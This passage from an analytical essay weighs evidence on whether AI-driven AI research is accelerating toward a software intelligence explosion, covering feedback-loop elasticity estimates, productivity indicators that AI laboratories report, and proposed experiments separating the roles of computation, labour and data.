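- the observer decides once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance.

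An observer who checked after every improvement would get more false alarms unless they demanded stronger evidence. Not knowing the starting rate would slow detection. An unproved calculation by Li and colleagues suggests that the observer would then need about 1.6 times as many improvements. With doublings, that would be about 14 improvements, leaving around two weeks.

Counting improvements is also hard in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced, and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. An observer who had counted each manuscript as an improvement would have had to revise the count. But people inside a company could see things that the ideal observer can't, such as how much work the AI systems do.

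An analyst's prior still matters after the test. If false positives and false negatives each have a 5% chance, a finding of acceleration multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. An analyst who started at 15% would then be at 77%, and one who started at 74% would be at 98%. In any of the cases in the table, though, the finding could come too late for policies that take a year to set up, so decisions about them must rest largely on evidence from before full automation.

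### Is the feedback loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop from data on current AI systems. They measure each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. In their simplest empirical version, progress accelerates without any growth in people or hardware when

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

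Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research, r, at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate the last factor at 6.5 based on past models, which means that multiplying efficiency by 2.72 raises the index by 6.5 points.

The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, so the loop is less than two thirds as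 strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger. The conclusion depends heavily on r. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 8% a point, and the fourfold gain would be just enough to reach it. The gain per point could also have risen recently, which the 9% average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the latest nine of the 16 points, the loop would have reached the threshold over those nine points even with r at 1.

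Chan and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same paper when they write that productivity gains are below the threshold but likely approaching it, so the two statements should not count as separate evidence.

To improve the calculation, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for three kinds of data: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. The spending shares matter because research effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by those shares. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share spent on running AI researchers.

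Including that missing share could change the estimate of r substantially. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose this input averaged 5% of research spending over those six months, while the other inputs and algorithmic efficiency each kept tripling every year. Research effort would then have grown at a continuous rate of about 1.5 a year instead of 1.1, and the estimate of r would fall from 1 to 0.73. If efficiency had also grown faster, the estimate could have stayed the same or risen.

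### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish other signs that AI is speeding up their research, but most of these don't measure r.

| Indicator | Value in 2026 | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the code Anthropic approves | over 80% in May | neither r nor the initial speed-up |
| Share of Anthropic's research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March, 26% in August | neither, but how close full automation is |
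| Running time of OpenAI's AI agents | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August | neither on its own |
| Share of OpenAI's research computation that runs AI for internal coding | up 100-fold in six months | r, together with data on efficiency |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff report | about 4 times | the initial speed-up, loosely |
| METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress | about twice as fast as in the past | the initial speed-up |

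The rise from 1% to 26% should change a forecast of when AI will do all the research more than a forecast of what happens afterwards. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks remain. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the same staff would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

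A productivity gain also overstates the gain in progress if extra research labour brings diminishing returns. At Forethought's median of 0.3 for returns to parallel labour, quadrupling effective labour multiplies the pace of research by only 4^0.3, or about 1.5. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times from AI, less than half of what Anthropic's staff reported. People may also misjudge their own gains, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect.

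OpenAI's agent-workdays measure how long AI runs, not how much useful research it does. An agent that spends a day on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the day finding a better training method. Li and colleagues point out that such figures don't estimate effective research labour or r, and that OpenAI's report mentions growing computation and the continuing need for human direction as complications.

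METR's estimate comes closest to measuring acceleration directly. A twofold acceleration while people still do much of the research makes a large speed-up at full automation more plausible. But if AI has already found the easiest improvements, full automation could have less to add. Like any fixed speed-up, a twofold acceleration provides little evidence about r.

The companies measured themselves, except in METR's work, which depended on Anthropic's data. A company could gain from reporting high figures when it seeks investors and low ones when it faces regulation. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports on these indicators, including to outside auditors, because AI companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. To help estimate r, such reports would need to cover research inputs and efficiency gains over the same period,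 since even a larger and more precisely reported share of automated work would not be enough.

### Experiments that could separate the models

Historical records fit several explanations because data, computation and staff all grew together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments that change one of the three at a time.

One experiment would randomly assign computing budgets to research teams and compare how much they improve AI software. This would test whether a shortage of computation could stop an explosion on fixed hardware. If research output is again proportional to K^ε × L^(1−ε), where K is computation, acceleration requires (1 − ε) × r > 1. If r is 1.89, ε must be below 0.47, so a team with a tenth of the usual computation must achieve at least 34% of the usual progress. If r is 1.26, it must achieve at least 62%. If ε is two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from spending,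 the team would achieve only 22%.

A result above these levels would be evidence for an explosion, and one below them would be evidence against it. If teams with little computation borrowed ideas from better-funded ones, the comparison could make computation look less important than it is. A trial with a tenfold difference in budgets also may not show what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold while hardware stayed the same.

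Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the experiment. AI labour could replace people in it, or researchers could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both. If a manager expected almost no gain from doubling either input alone but twice the progress from doubling both, that would suggest that the inputs complement each other and that extra AI researchers on fixed hardware would achieve little. The survey would cost far less but would measure only the managers' opinions.

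Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones. If small runs reliably predict what works at the largest scale, useful experiments need not grow with the biggest models, which would favour Whitfill and Wu's estimate that labour can replace computation. Unreliable predictions would make their other estimate more credible.

A related problem is that many past improvements helped mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training computation. But developers may have found improvements for large models simply because they were building large models. Researchers could test this by looking for improvements that work with a small, fixed amount of computation. If they found many, the historical pattern would be a weaker argument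 against an explosion.

In another experiment, researchers could measure how much software progress comes from better data by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data. Ho and Whitfill say that a large contribution from data could lower the chance of a software intelligence explosion. How much lower depends on whether AI systems can produce the data without people. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI systems may help build the environments in which later systems train, so some of these gains might continue without human work. Data from slow biology experiments would be harder to replace.

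The test of computation is probably most valuable for deciding whether to adopt the policy in the earlier example. An analyst who gives equal weight to a 74% and a 0.3% chance of acceleration should adopt the policy, which lowers the expected risk by 0.7 points. Learning first which figure is right would be worth about another 0.5 points, because the analyst could reject the policy in the half of cases where it does almost nothing. That is about eight times what the 20% measurement of r is worth to the vision analyst.

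A real experiment would achieve only part of that gain, and showing that a method works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill expect experiments to improve the evidence but not to settle the question, partly because the equation used to interpret the results could still be wrong. One reader of their proposal would rather study what prevents AI from doing particular research tasks, such as difficulty learning from few examples or continuing to learn after training. Progress on those obstacles would help show whether full automation is near, but estimating what happens afterwards would still require data on how research effort improves software.
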